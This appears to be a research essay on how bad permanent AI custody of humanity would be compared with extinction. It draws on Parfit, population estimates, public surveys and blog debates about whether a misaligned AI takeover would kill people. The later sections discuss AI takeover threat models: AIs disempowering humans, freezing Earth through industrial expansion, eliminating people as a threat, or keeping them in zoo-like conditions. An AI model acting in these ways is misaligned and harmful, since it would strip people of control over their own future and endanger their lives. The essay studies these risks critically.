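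All this depends on counting people who might never exist. Bostrom also considered a person-affecting form of utilitarianism, on which it matters how our actions affect people who exist regardless of what we do, but we have no general reason to change which future people come into existence. On that view, the 10²³ settlers don't count. He thought its supporters should still accept a modified version of his conclusion, because people alive now could gain a great deal from advanced technology, including much longer lives, and would lose these benefits if they died in a catastrophe. A custodian that gave everyone now alive the same benefits could be nearly as good as peace on this view, no matter how many stars stayed empty.

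### Two placements from one paper

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave several enormous figures and a much smaller one. He quoted Parfit's comparison of the three outcomes and applied its reasoning to existential catastrophes in general.

He calculated the smaller figure by taking Parfit's billion years and assuming that the Earth could support at least one billion people. That gives at least 10¹⁶ future lives, a tenth of the Earth-only baseline because his population is a tenth as large. He then wrote that the relevant number is the total number of descendants we could have, on Earth or elsewhere. His lower bound for biological humans was 10³⁴ years of life, or 10³² lives of 100 years. For minds running on computers, it was 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life, or 10⁵² lives.

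Suppose an AI keeps one billion people living well on Earth for the full billion years. The share of lives lost is 0 measured against Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ against 10³², and 1 − 10⁻³⁶ against 10⁵². A reader could therefore rank AI custody level with peace using the paper's first figure, or next to extinction using either of the others.

Bostrom used the small figure to show that preventing extinction is hugely important even if nobody ever leaves the Earth. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. A low estimate is cautious for that purpose, because extinction loses the whole future and a bigger future would only strengthen his case. But where custody falls on Parfit's scale depends on the size of the future, so a low estimate isn't cautious there.

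Bostrom's paper classifies permanent stagnation, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the point at which its control over nature is close to the greatest possible. People held on Earth for ever with limited technology seem to fit this description. If the AI reaches technological maturity without them, the outcome might count instead as flawed realisation, which Bostrom also considers an existential catastrophe.

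### How large the later estimates are

Bostrom made his next estimate in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that *How big is the cosmic endowment* reproduces. He assumed that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on or make habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. According to Pablo (2022), in an entry for the Effective Altruism Forum's online encyclopedia, Bostrom put the number of stars within reach at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. With 10²⁰ stars, the assumptions give 10³⁵ biological lives. If each star's computers run simulated human brains for as long as the star shines, there would be at least 10⁵⁸ digital lives.

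Newberry estimated how many people there will be on average, allowing for the chance that people die out early, rather than how many there could be, as the estimates above do. He began with a future in which people stay on Earth. Our species has survived so long that its chance of natural extinction is probably less than 1 in 87,000 each year, and mammal species typically last between one and ten million years. He took one million years as a reasonable estimate of how long humanity would last if it faced only natural dangers. With 11 billion people alive at a time, that comes to a little over 100 trillion lives (10¹⁴), about a thousand times as many as have been lived so far.

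He considered this estimate conservative. Disasters of our own making could at worst cut the million years to zero, while better protection could extend them to hundreds of millions, so uncertainty tends to raise the average.

Newberry estimated about 10²⁷ lives for a settled Solar System by multiplying 20 quintillion people by 2.5 billion years, half the time until the Sun leaves its present stable phase. For the Milky Way, he took the longest possible duration to be ten trillion years, roughly when stars will stop forming. He halved this to get an average, then halved it again to allow for the possibility that the vacuum of space will collapse. The result is 10³⁵ or 10³⁶ lives, depending on rounding. His overall expected total, including digital minds, is around 10³⁰.

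Estimates of how many digital minds a star could support differ by a factor of a million. Newberry assumed that a digital mind would use about as much power as a human brain, 20 watts, and that one percent of a star's output would be available, which gives about 10²³ minds per star. Bostrom's 2003 figures give 10²⁵, and those in *Superintelligence* give about 10²⁹. On all three estimates, custody is close to extinction on Parfit's scale.

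In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) used Newberry's scenarios to defend the claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. They thought any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings must be at least 10²⁴. They also tried a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and an Earth-bound one of 10¹⁴, to avoid resting their whole case on small chances of spectacular futures.

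Here is where an excellent custodianship falls on Parfit's scale when the estimates of 10¹⁷ or more are used for the future under peace. In such a custodianship, a population of ten billion lives as well as it would under peace, for a billion years.

| Estimate | Future lives under peace | Loss share of excellent custody |
|---|---|---|
| Earth-only baseline | 10¹⁷ | 0 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, low | 10¹⁸ | 0.9 |
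| Greaves and MacAskill, main | 10²⁴ | 1 − 10⁻⁷ |
| Newberry, Solar System | 10²⁷ | 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Cosmic baseline, from Bostrom's 2003 figures | 10³⁰ | 1 − 10⁻¹³ |
| Bostrom 2014, biological | 10³⁵ | 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Bostrom 2014, digital | 10⁵⁸ | 1 − 10⁻⁴¹ |

The estimate of 10¹⁴ lives is smaller than the number under this custodian because it covers only a million years. If the AI's rule also ended after a million years, the loss share would be about 0. If the AI kept humanity alive for a billion years when it would have lasted only a million on its own, custody would be a thousand times better than peace, with a loss share of −999.

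The loss share in the table rises from 0 to 0.99 as the number of future lives increases from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹. After that, it makes very little difference whether the future holds 10³⁰ lives or 10⁵⁸. The loss share depends mainly on whether the future holds many more lives than the Earth alone could support.

Even a small chance of settling other stars puts custody close to extinction in expectation. Suppose people at peace have one chance in a billion of reaching the cosmic baseline and otherwise stay on Earth for a billion years. The expected number of lives is then about 10²¹, and excellent custody has a loss share of 0.9999. The chance of settlement would have to fall to one in ten trillion before custody was halfway between peace and extinction. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it would be unreasonable to be so confident that settlement won't happen, because no known scientific obstacle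 rules it out. Some later writers doubt that it ever would, but they would need to be extraordinarily sure to bring custody back towards peace this way. The other option is to refuse to let tiny probabilities of huge outcomes decide the question, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their own argument may depend on how we treat such probabilities.

Newberry calculates the expected number of future lives for an extremely sceptical reader, who gives people one chance in 10,000 of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further, and expects a trillionth of future resources to support digital minds. He reports 10²⁸ lives, but his listed inputs give about 10²³. That is one ten-thousandth of 10²⁷, and digital minds add only a tenth of a percent if they are a billion times as efficient, as he assumes for this reader. Custody still has a loss share of 0.999999 under the corrected figure,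 which is 100,000 times smaller than his.

This result doesn't depend on reaching other stars. Newberry estimated that the Earth alone could support about 10¹⁴ digital minds at a time. If people at peace would have filled the planet with digital minds, and the AI keeps only ten billion biological people, it preserves one life in 10,000, so the loss share is 0.9999.

So far this report has assumed that the rest of the universe stays empty under the custodian. Greaves and MacAskill expect otherwise. They describe an AI with an incentive to "eliminate or permanently suppress human beings", and note that in the classic version of this scenario the AI then settles other star systems for its own purposes. It might create an enormous workforce of other AIs, whose welfare would matter morally if they were conscious.

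On the total view, the welfare of the AI's own minds would far outweigh everything that happened to the people on Earth. If 10²³ such minds had lives one percent as good as human lives at peace, the loss share would fall to 0.99, an improvement a hundred billion times as large as the one from keeping ten billion people happy. If their lives were as good as ours, there would be almost no loss. If their lives were slightly worse than nothing, at −0.1, the loss share would be 1.1. Custody is close to extinction on this scale only if the AI's minds add roughly no net welfare, either because they have no welfare or because their good and bad lives cancel out.

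### Parfit on the galaxy

Parfit himself later wrote about other stars. In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) he called the present the "hinge of history". He thought that if we act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its most dangerous period, and our descendants could spread through the galaxy if they needed to. In the third volume (2017) he wrote that what now matters most is how we respond to risks to humanity's survival, and that our descendants or successors could end these risks by spreading through the galaxy. He added that having successors matters even more if we are the only rational beings in the universe, and that they could exist for "billions of years".

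In both passages Parfit presents settlement as a way of surviving. He gave no number of people per star and calculated no total. The remarks show that he had a larger future in mind than the one he described in 1984, but they don't commit him to the arithmetic that puts custody at 1 − 10⁻¹³. His word "successors" could include beings who aren't human, but he doesn't seem to have meant ones who took power from us.

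Parfit's last paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), comes closer to custody. He imagined that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but only in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses this, and human history ends when they die. Parfit thought it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people, given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years, "here and elsewhere in our galaxy". A kind AI could impose the same exchange of children for longer life. If ten billion people each lived a thousand years, that would equal 10¹¹ ordinary lives, which is one millionth of the Earth-only future and a far smaller part of the cosmic one.

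Parfit never accepted the total view, however, and the theory he was developing at the end of his life treats numbers differently. Beard and Kaczmarek reconstruct it from his published and unpublished papers in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*. One part, the Simple View, holds that every life worth living is good in itself and that adding more such lives never loses its value. By itself, this favours the settled supercluster as strongly as the total view does. Another part, the Imprecise Lexical View, holds that it is better for many people with a high quality of life to exist than for any number of people whose lives are worth living but much less good in certain ways. The relevant differences include art, science, deep love and friendship, and other achievements.

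Beard and Kaczmarek apply this to a version of the 99 percent war in which the survivors' descendants live on for millions of years with lives barely worth living. Extinction would still take away a vast amount of welfare, but they conclude that the step from peace to the war is now the greater loss, because that is when the best things in life disappear. This uses Parfit's own principles to reverse his original ranking of the two steps.

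On this theory, as for the second group Parfit described in 1984, a comfortable life under an AI would be a disaster if people had nothing left to achieve, even on the Earth-only baseline. If the AI preserved the best things in life, the number of lives would matter again, and ten billion excellent lives would be much less good than 10²³ lives of the same quality. How much less is hard to say, because calculating the share of value lost requires a single scale, and Parfit doubted that such different goods could be measured on one. He also expected future people, or "supra-humans", to achieve great goods that we can't yet imagine. Some of these may be out of reach for people whom an AI doesn't allow to leave the Earth or change themselves.

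## 2019 to 2026: how people judge the comparison when asked

Parfit guessed that most people would find the step from peace to the 99 percent war greater than the step from that war to extinction. Nobody tested this for 35 years. Schubert, Caviola and Faber then put a version of the question to members of the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), and most answered as Parfit had expected. But small changes to the question led many people to give the other answer.

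### The first test of Parfit's guess

Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone. Only participants who put no catastrophe first and everyone dying last were then asked which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two.

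The researchers dropped Parfit's word "peace" because its pleasant associations might affect the answers, and they did not specify a nuclear war because they saw no reason to. They also lowered the death toll from 99 percent to 80 to make it more plausible that humanity could recover.

That last change should make Parfit's guess less likely to be right. With ten billion people, the smaller catastrophe kills eight billion and extinction kills two billion more, so the first step is four times as big in deaths, instead of 99 times. A likelier recovery also shrinks the first step for anyone who cares about the long-term future. Even so, only 50 of the 213 British participants (23 percent) who answered the question in this basic form thought the second step was greater. The rest were in effect giving the 80 percent catastrophe a loss share above 0.5, though their answers don't show whether they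 had 0.6 or 0.99 in mind.

Other participants saw one of four variations, which the researchers designed to find out why so few people chose the second step:

- In the zebra version, the catastrophes kill 80 or 100 percent of the world's zebras, and no people.
- In the sterilization version, 80 or 100 percent of people become unable to have children, but nobody dies.
- The long-term prompt keeps the original outcomes and adds a reminder to consider their long-term consequences. It points out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future, but would have no future after extinction.
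- In the utopia version, humanity lives on for a very long time without war, crime or depression, either straight away or after recovering from the 80 percent catastrophe. Extinction means that all human knowledge and culture are lost for ever.

This is how many people found the second step greater, out of those who gave the expected ranking:

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
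|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (original outcomes) | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not run | not run |
| Sterilization | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | not run | not run |
| Long-term prompt | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not run | not run |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

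The full samples were 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Leaving out those who gave an unexpected ranking raises the percentages somewhat but doesn't explain the pattern. Among everyone in the British groups, the figure is 19 percent for the control version and 67 percent for the utopia version.

The sterilization result is the least certain. The sterilization scenario raised the share by 23 percentage points in Britain but by only 10 in the United States, where the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The American data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a rise of nearly 20 points.

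### What the answers suggest about custody

None of these versions tests custodial survival. In a 2018 talk on the research, *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert explicitly set aside catastrophes that permanently curtail humanity's potential without causing extinction. In all the versions about people, the middle outcome leaves survivors who are free to rebuild. Two of the versions still provide some evidence of how people might judge custody.

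Universal sterilization is close to the case in which an AI looks after one last generation. It removes the killing but keeps the loss of the future, as custody largely does when measured against the cosmic baseline. If people chose the first step only because of the killing, nearly everyone should choose the second when sterilization replaces it. Slightly under half did in Britain, and fewer than three in ten did in the United States.

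One explanation is that sterilization still has victims. Billions of people who may have wanted children can't have them, and the first step still has four times as many victims as the second. A comfortable custodianship might have no victims of this kind. People who judge mainly by immediate harm would then presumably put it near peace, and far above a catastrophe that kills 80 percent, no matter how many stars were left unsettled.

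By contrast, when the utopia version told people that extinction would cost humanity a wonderful future, two thirds or more of them thought the second step was greater. Schubert and colleagues take the gap between this version and the long-term prompt as a sign that the quality of the lost future matters to people, and this is probably right. But the utopia version also makes recovery certain, while the prompt only says it is possible, so some of the gap may come from greater confidence that the survivors would recover. In his talk, Schubert called the utopia version a very strong manipulation and doubted that quite as many people would choose the second step if the description were weaker.

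The responses to the utopia version don't show that people would put custody near extinction if somebody described the future it forecloses. That version describes a long and happy future in which humanity recovers "to its original size" after the catastrophe, and it doesn't mention other stars. An AI could in principle provide everything in it, from the end of war to the end of depression, since the description doesn't specify who is in charge. On the cosmic baseline, custody differs from peace almost entirely in the number of people, which the study never varied.

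In a preliminary study, 183 Americans rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). On the total view, it does, other things being equal. The average answer was 4.45, slightly above the midpoint. People who leaned towards yes were more likely to find extinction bad, but the correlation was weak (0.22). If this lukewarm attitude is typical, the prospect of ten trillion times as many happy people may impress the public less than it impresses someone who compares outcomes by adding up lives.

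A direct test would be easy to write. It would put custody between no catastrophe and extinction and ask which difference is greater. Someone who thinks only about deaths should choose the second difference, because the first involves no deaths. Someone who holds the total view on the cosmic baseline should choose the first, because custody already loses almost everything. Both would give the opposite answer to Parfit's question. The total view on the Earth-only baseline also favours the second difference if the people in custody live well, so the question would have to specify whether people at peace would have settled other stars. Otherwise, a person who had never thought about the future and a person who expected humanity to stay on Earth would give the same answer for different reasons.

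### Why people think extinction is bad

Most people surveyed think human extinction would be bad. In the preliminary study, 78 percent said so. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither, and somewhat smaller majorities said bad.

| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
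|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 (185 people) | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 2023 (143 people) | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, 2024 (251 people) | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

So about three people in ten don't accept the assumption behind the loss share, that a future with people in it is better than extinction. Some of them may expect the future to be bad. Schubert mentioned an earlier study in which people thought, on average, that the future would be slightly worse than the present, and he suspected this pessimism was one of the main reasons they cared so little about extinction.

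Coleman and colleagues gave their first American sample a list of possible reasons why extinction might be good or bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for considering it bad were that all human progress would be lost, that we would fail in our duty to protect future generations, and that the people dying would suffer. Most participants also pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone with great suffering. They considered a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average thought even a painless one was bad.

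A decent custodian would avoid the suffering and could preserve most past progress, though perhaps not the chance of more. It is less obvious whether custody breaks the duty to future generations. The generations living under the AI might be safer than any before them, but they would have no say in their own future, and the people who would have lived around other stars would never exist. It isn't clear that participants meant to include these people, since we don't usually think of ensuring that someone is born as protecting them.

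The rest of the research was about how highly people prioritize reducing the risk of extinction. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another American sample ranked it sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

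This wasn't because people thought extinction was very unlikely. Their median estimates of its probability were 5 percent over the next 100 years in the United States and 15 percent this century in China. But the median American thought the probability would have to be 30 percent before extinction deserved to be the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 percent.

Two experiments tried to change these priorities. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. They then answered the same question about a risk to the whole world. Thinking about the city first made the larger stakes more obvious, and the median probability they required for extinction was 9.5 percent, compared with 20 percent in the control group. But the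 two groups gave about the same answers when choosing between spending on extinction risks and spending on things like healthcare and education.

In the second experiment, researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching half of the 568 American participants to calculate expected value. One exercise showed that preparing for a volcanic eruption was worth the cost because an eruption, though unlikely, could kill thousands of people. Most people learned the method, and 85 percent got at least two of the three practice problems right. They were then told to apply it to extinction. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise current issues) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction risks), the trained group averaged −0.69 and the untrained group −0.68. The training did make people think extinction was less likely, with a median estimate of 5 percent in the trained group and 12 percent in the untrained group.

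The control group in the city experiment averaged +0.54 on the same scale, so two groups of untrained Americans, questioned two months apart, averaged on opposite sides of the midpoint. This gives some reason to doubt Coleman and colleagues' suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. The order and wording of the earlier questions differed between the experiments, and this may have affected people's answers more than either lesson did.

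The training's failure doesn't show that people reject the reasoning that places custody near extinction. Participants weren't taught how large the loss from extinction might be or asked to count future lives. Someone who thinks extinction is about as bad as ten billion deaths can do the calculation correctly and still put healthcare first. The researchers acknowledge that they did not rigorously examine how much more people care about those already alive than about future people, which might explain the result.

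### Surveys that mention AI control

No published survey or experiment seems to have asked people to compare extinction directly with permanent AI control or a permanent dystopia, though several come close.

A well-known question in surveys of AI researchers combines the two outcomes. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. It also describes a survey that asked an audience at Harvard an adapted version of the question and got a mean of 50.5 percent. A researcher who expects custody and one who expects extinction can give the same number. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" makes the answers even harder to interpret,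 because someone who thinks comfortable custody isn't severe might not count it.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) comes closest to a comparison. In it, 118 AI experts and 396 registered US voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Extinction and a dystopia imposed by AI were separate items rated on the same scale. Overall, voters rated the risks as more likely and higher in impact than experts did. But separate ratings are a poor measure of the distance between two very bad outcomes, because a person who gives both the highest rating may think they are equally bad, or may think one is worse but have no higher rating to give it. A dystopia is also only one kind of custody, and one of the worse kinds.

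An older online survey, Tegmark's (2017) *Superintelligence survey*, asked readers which of 12 futures they preferred, and 14,866 people had taken it when the results appeared. Conn (2017) summarises the options in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. A "Benevolent Dictator" AI runs society under strict rules that most people are happy with, a "Protector God" hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and a "Zookeeper" keeps some humans, who lament their fate. In other options, AI gets rid of humanity or humanity destroys itself. The options are a good list of the forms custody could take, but the respondents were self-selected, and a person's favourite future doesn't show how far apart they would place the Zookeeper and extinction.

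Members of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, considered during its *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) whether it is better, on the margin, to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. Where to put effort depends on what people can change as well as on how bad each outcome is, so someone could think custody is nearly as bad as extinction and still vote for work on extinction because they think extinction is easier to prevent.

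According to *Better Dead Than Red*, a page on the history of civil defence, 82 percent of Americans in a 1961 poll preferred nuclear war to communism. This doesn't show that they judged domination to be worse than extinction, because they had good reason to hope that they and their country would survive a war. With the Berlin crisis under way, the question may also have measured defiance more than anything else. But if people really would rather risk death than live under a foreign power, a comfortable life under AI control might look much worse to them than a count of victims suggests.

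### Moral judgment or inattention

Schubert and colleagues write that their participants' answers don't necessarily reflect well-considered views about how bad extinction is, and that people who thought more carefully might be more inclined to agree with Parfit. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert adds that people's views on the subject may be "relatively unstable", partly because the questions are hard and partly because most people have hardly thought about them.

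The long-term prompt is the best evidence for this. It contained little that people couldn't have worked out for themselves, yet the share choosing the second step roughly doubled in both countries. People who change their answer when someone mentions a consideration probably hadn't already considered it and decided it was unimportant.

However, all the prompting went in one direction. Asked after his talk whether the team had considered a prompt that emphasized the suffering instead, Schubert said they hadn't. If a vivid description of eight billion deaths moved people back to choosing the first step, the long-term prompt would look less like a correction and more like a nudge the other way. People may also guess from a prompt which answer the researchers want.

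Inattention can't be the whole explanation either. About half the British participants who read the prompt, and six in ten of the Americans, still chose the first step. So did a third of the Americans in the utopia version, even though the text said humanity would fully recover and flourish for a very long time. Some may have skimmed the text, while others may sincerely believe, in line with a person-affecting view, that killing eight billion people is worse than preventing any number of people from existing.

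The paper offers a second piece of evidence that reflection favours Parfit's answer. In both public samples, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures the tendency to resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to choose the second step. The effect seems small, with an odds ratio of 1.2 in the United States. (The paper gives 1.6 for Britain, but this looks like a misprint, since the coefficient of 0.15 printed beside it implies about 1.16.) Resisting one's first answer is also not the same as having good moral judgment.

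Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, 86 percent agreed with Parfit without any prompting. The researchers recruited them through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and related social media groups, where his argument is familiar. Their views deserve to be taken seriously because they have probably thought about the question far more than the average participant. But many may have chosen the cause because they already found the argument convincing, so their agreement isn't independent support for it.

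Philosophers rely on judgments like these too, usually without a survey. McMahan's claim that hardly anyone would think staying on one planet as bad as extinction is a guess about public opinion, as Parfit's was, and is open to the same doubt. People may be unconcerned that the second planet is empty only because they haven't pictured anybody living there. Anyone who dismisses the public's first answer to Parfit's question as a result of inattention should be just as suspicious of the feeling that a comfortable life under an AI couldn't be nearly as bad as extinction. But if people still had that feeling after thinking carefully about everyone who might have lived beyond Earth, inattention would not explain it, and it would be evidence against ranking outcomes by the number of lives in them.

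## 2022 to 2026: takeovers that leave people alive

While psychologists were asking the public about human extinction, people who work on AI risk were debating, mostly in blog posts and comments, whether an AI takeover would cause it. They never agreed on how likely people are to survive, but they disagreed far less about how valuable survival would be.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024) lists the main earlier exchanges. In the first, from 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI, denied that decision theory gives us any assurance of a good future. Paul Christiano, who also works on making AI do what people want, replied to Soares's later posts that AI could well be somewhat nice to us, as humans are somewhat nice to animals.

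### What it costs to leave people alive

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considered an AI that doesn't care about people. It could still use the energy stored in living things, and if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might also build a rival. Soares thought it would be easier for the AI to get rid of them than to guard against a rival.

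Christiano replied that Soares should put numbers on this. Christiano himself guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by saving time. An AI that built up its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he thought keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by something like a month. A month is one 12-billionth of a billion years, which is within his range.

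The AI would have so little to gain that even a very weak preference about people would decide what it did. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that humanity would spend much more than that on many things, including treating fictional characters well. He expected an AI's preferences to be messy too, and saw many ways it could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it.

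He still put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50 percent, mostly for reasons other than indifference. If several AIs were at war, a few days' delay could make one of them lose, even though AI society as a whole would lose almost nothing by waiting. A weak AI might be able to win only by killing people or threatening to. An AI might also have a goal that leaves no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

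Soares replied that he had meant the post to address only a completely indifferent AI. He thought that making an AI care about us even slightly is almost as hard as making it fully share our goals. He found it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of us, which he didn't count as survival. People preserving a wilderness might likewise redesign it so that the animals stopped suffering.

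His point about a rival AI looks weaker. Another commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with what the humans need to stay alive. That seems right once the AI has won, though the guards might not help anyone during the takeover.

The following year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, argued against the cruder claim that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone simply because the Solar System is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) calculated that the Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. People couldn't expect to buy the sunlight with their labour either, because a superintelligence could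 probably produce more with it than they could.

Christiano could accept all of this. Yudkowsky himself wrote that Arnault could spend the $77 if he wanted to, and that whether he wants to matters far more than how rich he is. He also noted that keeping everyone's bodies running takes only 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Needing so little energy doesn't give the AI a motive to keep people alive, but it means a very small motive could be enough.

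Whether a slight motive to keep people alive would be enough depends on what kind of motive it is. One critic of this reasoning pointed out that a billionth of everything within reach might be an entire galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not one percent of it on apples. In the same way, an AI that slightly liked having people around might always choose the galaxy over keeping them.

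Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources however much it had. He thought even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. That is probably true of people, but whether it would be true of an AI is a central question in the disagreement. Nobody has settled it by observing an AI capable of taking a galaxy.

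Yudkowsky and Soares returned to small motives in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suppose that an AI comes to care slightly about free people getting what they want, and list ways this could go badly. The AI might grant any wish, until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for ever, or steer human development towards its own strange tastes. It might count all life forms almost equally as people, and so build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

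Christiano had already replied to a similar argument from Soares. He said that when ordinary people try to help a creature and find that it hates the help, they try something else, and that they don't need a perfect theory of its interests to avoid killing it. In response, Soares shifted his view slightly, coming to think there was at least one chance in a thousand that an AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred.

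In most of the book's examples, somebody stays alive, at least for a while. The examples are therefore better arguments that a custodianship would not be good than that humans would not survive. The quality of a custodianship matters a great deal on the Earth-only baseline but hardly changes the loss share on the cosmic one.

### How many people would die

Greenblatt gave the most detailed estimate in his 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he described as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He guessed that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 percent.

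He began with industrial expansion. Like Christiano, he thought that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He gave an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people. They might care about people themselves, or they might spare them because others, such as aliens they meet later, want humans to survive. More exotically, those others could be agents the AIs never meet but cooperate with because each side can predict what the other would do.

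A small motive might still fail. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a delay, be locked in an industrial race with each other, or neglect such a minor goal, as human organisations often do. Greenblatt gave these failures a combined chance of 20 percent, which leaves about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and works. He then made two small adjustments in our favour, because the AIs might care about people quite a lot or might not want to expand quickly.

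That covers only one of three ways for people to die. His guesses for all three are:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll, including extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| AIs that want people dead, or want to alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die in expectation |

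The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. That adds roughly 25 points, so on average he expects about half of all people to die.

The result depends heavily on the 85 percent. One reader who found the framework reasonable put the chance that the AIs care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Using 15 percent instead of 85 lowers the chance that a small motive exists and works from about 70 percent to 12. In a comment under Soares's 2023 post, Greenblatt himself first gave a 50 percent chance that the AIs kill more than 99 percent of people and, if so, a two in three chance that they kill everybody, which makes extinction about 33 percent likely. He later edited the comment and lowered the 50 percent to about 20.

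In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argued that an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. An average of one half can reflect a mix of these outcomes, even if a death toll near half the population is unlikely. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose or have to eliminate them as a threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. He compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

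Levin put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89 percent. He reached that figure from a 29 percent chance of extinction or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that between 1 and 99 percent of people die, and a 63 percent chance that fewer than 1 percent die. The 89 percent follows only if none of the outcomes in the last group are takeovers. His calculation therefore leaves out takeovers that spare nearly everyone, the case that matters most for custodial survival. He also groups the remnant with extinction, so his figures don't show how likely a small surviving population is.

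The writer of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is much more hopeful about survival, with about a 20 percent chance of extinction. The same writer gives only about a 2 percent chance that humanity gets a significant part of the resources of the cosmos. Most of what remains is survival on a tiny share. (These are estimates for the future as a whole, so they aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's, which assume a takeover.)

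MacAskill gave the newest estimate in a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's (2026) *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* He thought that if AI disempowered humanity, the chance of the human species continuing past 2100 would be more than 50 percent, and perhaps 80 percent or more. Sustaining all of current civilisation takes about one part in ten trillion of the Solar System's resources, and the species could survive on a small fraction of that. So only a few of the AIs would need to care, and only slightly. They might be nostalgic, keep promises they had made to win people over, or want humans for scientific experiments.

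The last of those motives isn't very comforting. A forecast that people survive also covers many outcomes that would be terrible even if humanity's future were confined to the Earth. MacAskill's estimate goes only a little beyond 2100, and Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct only if the takeover kills everyone within 300 years. Three centuries with a population of ten billion would contain 3 × 10¹⁰ lives, or 0.0000003 of the lives in the Earth-only future. People could survive by either definition and still lose almost all of that future.

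### What the forecasters think people would lose

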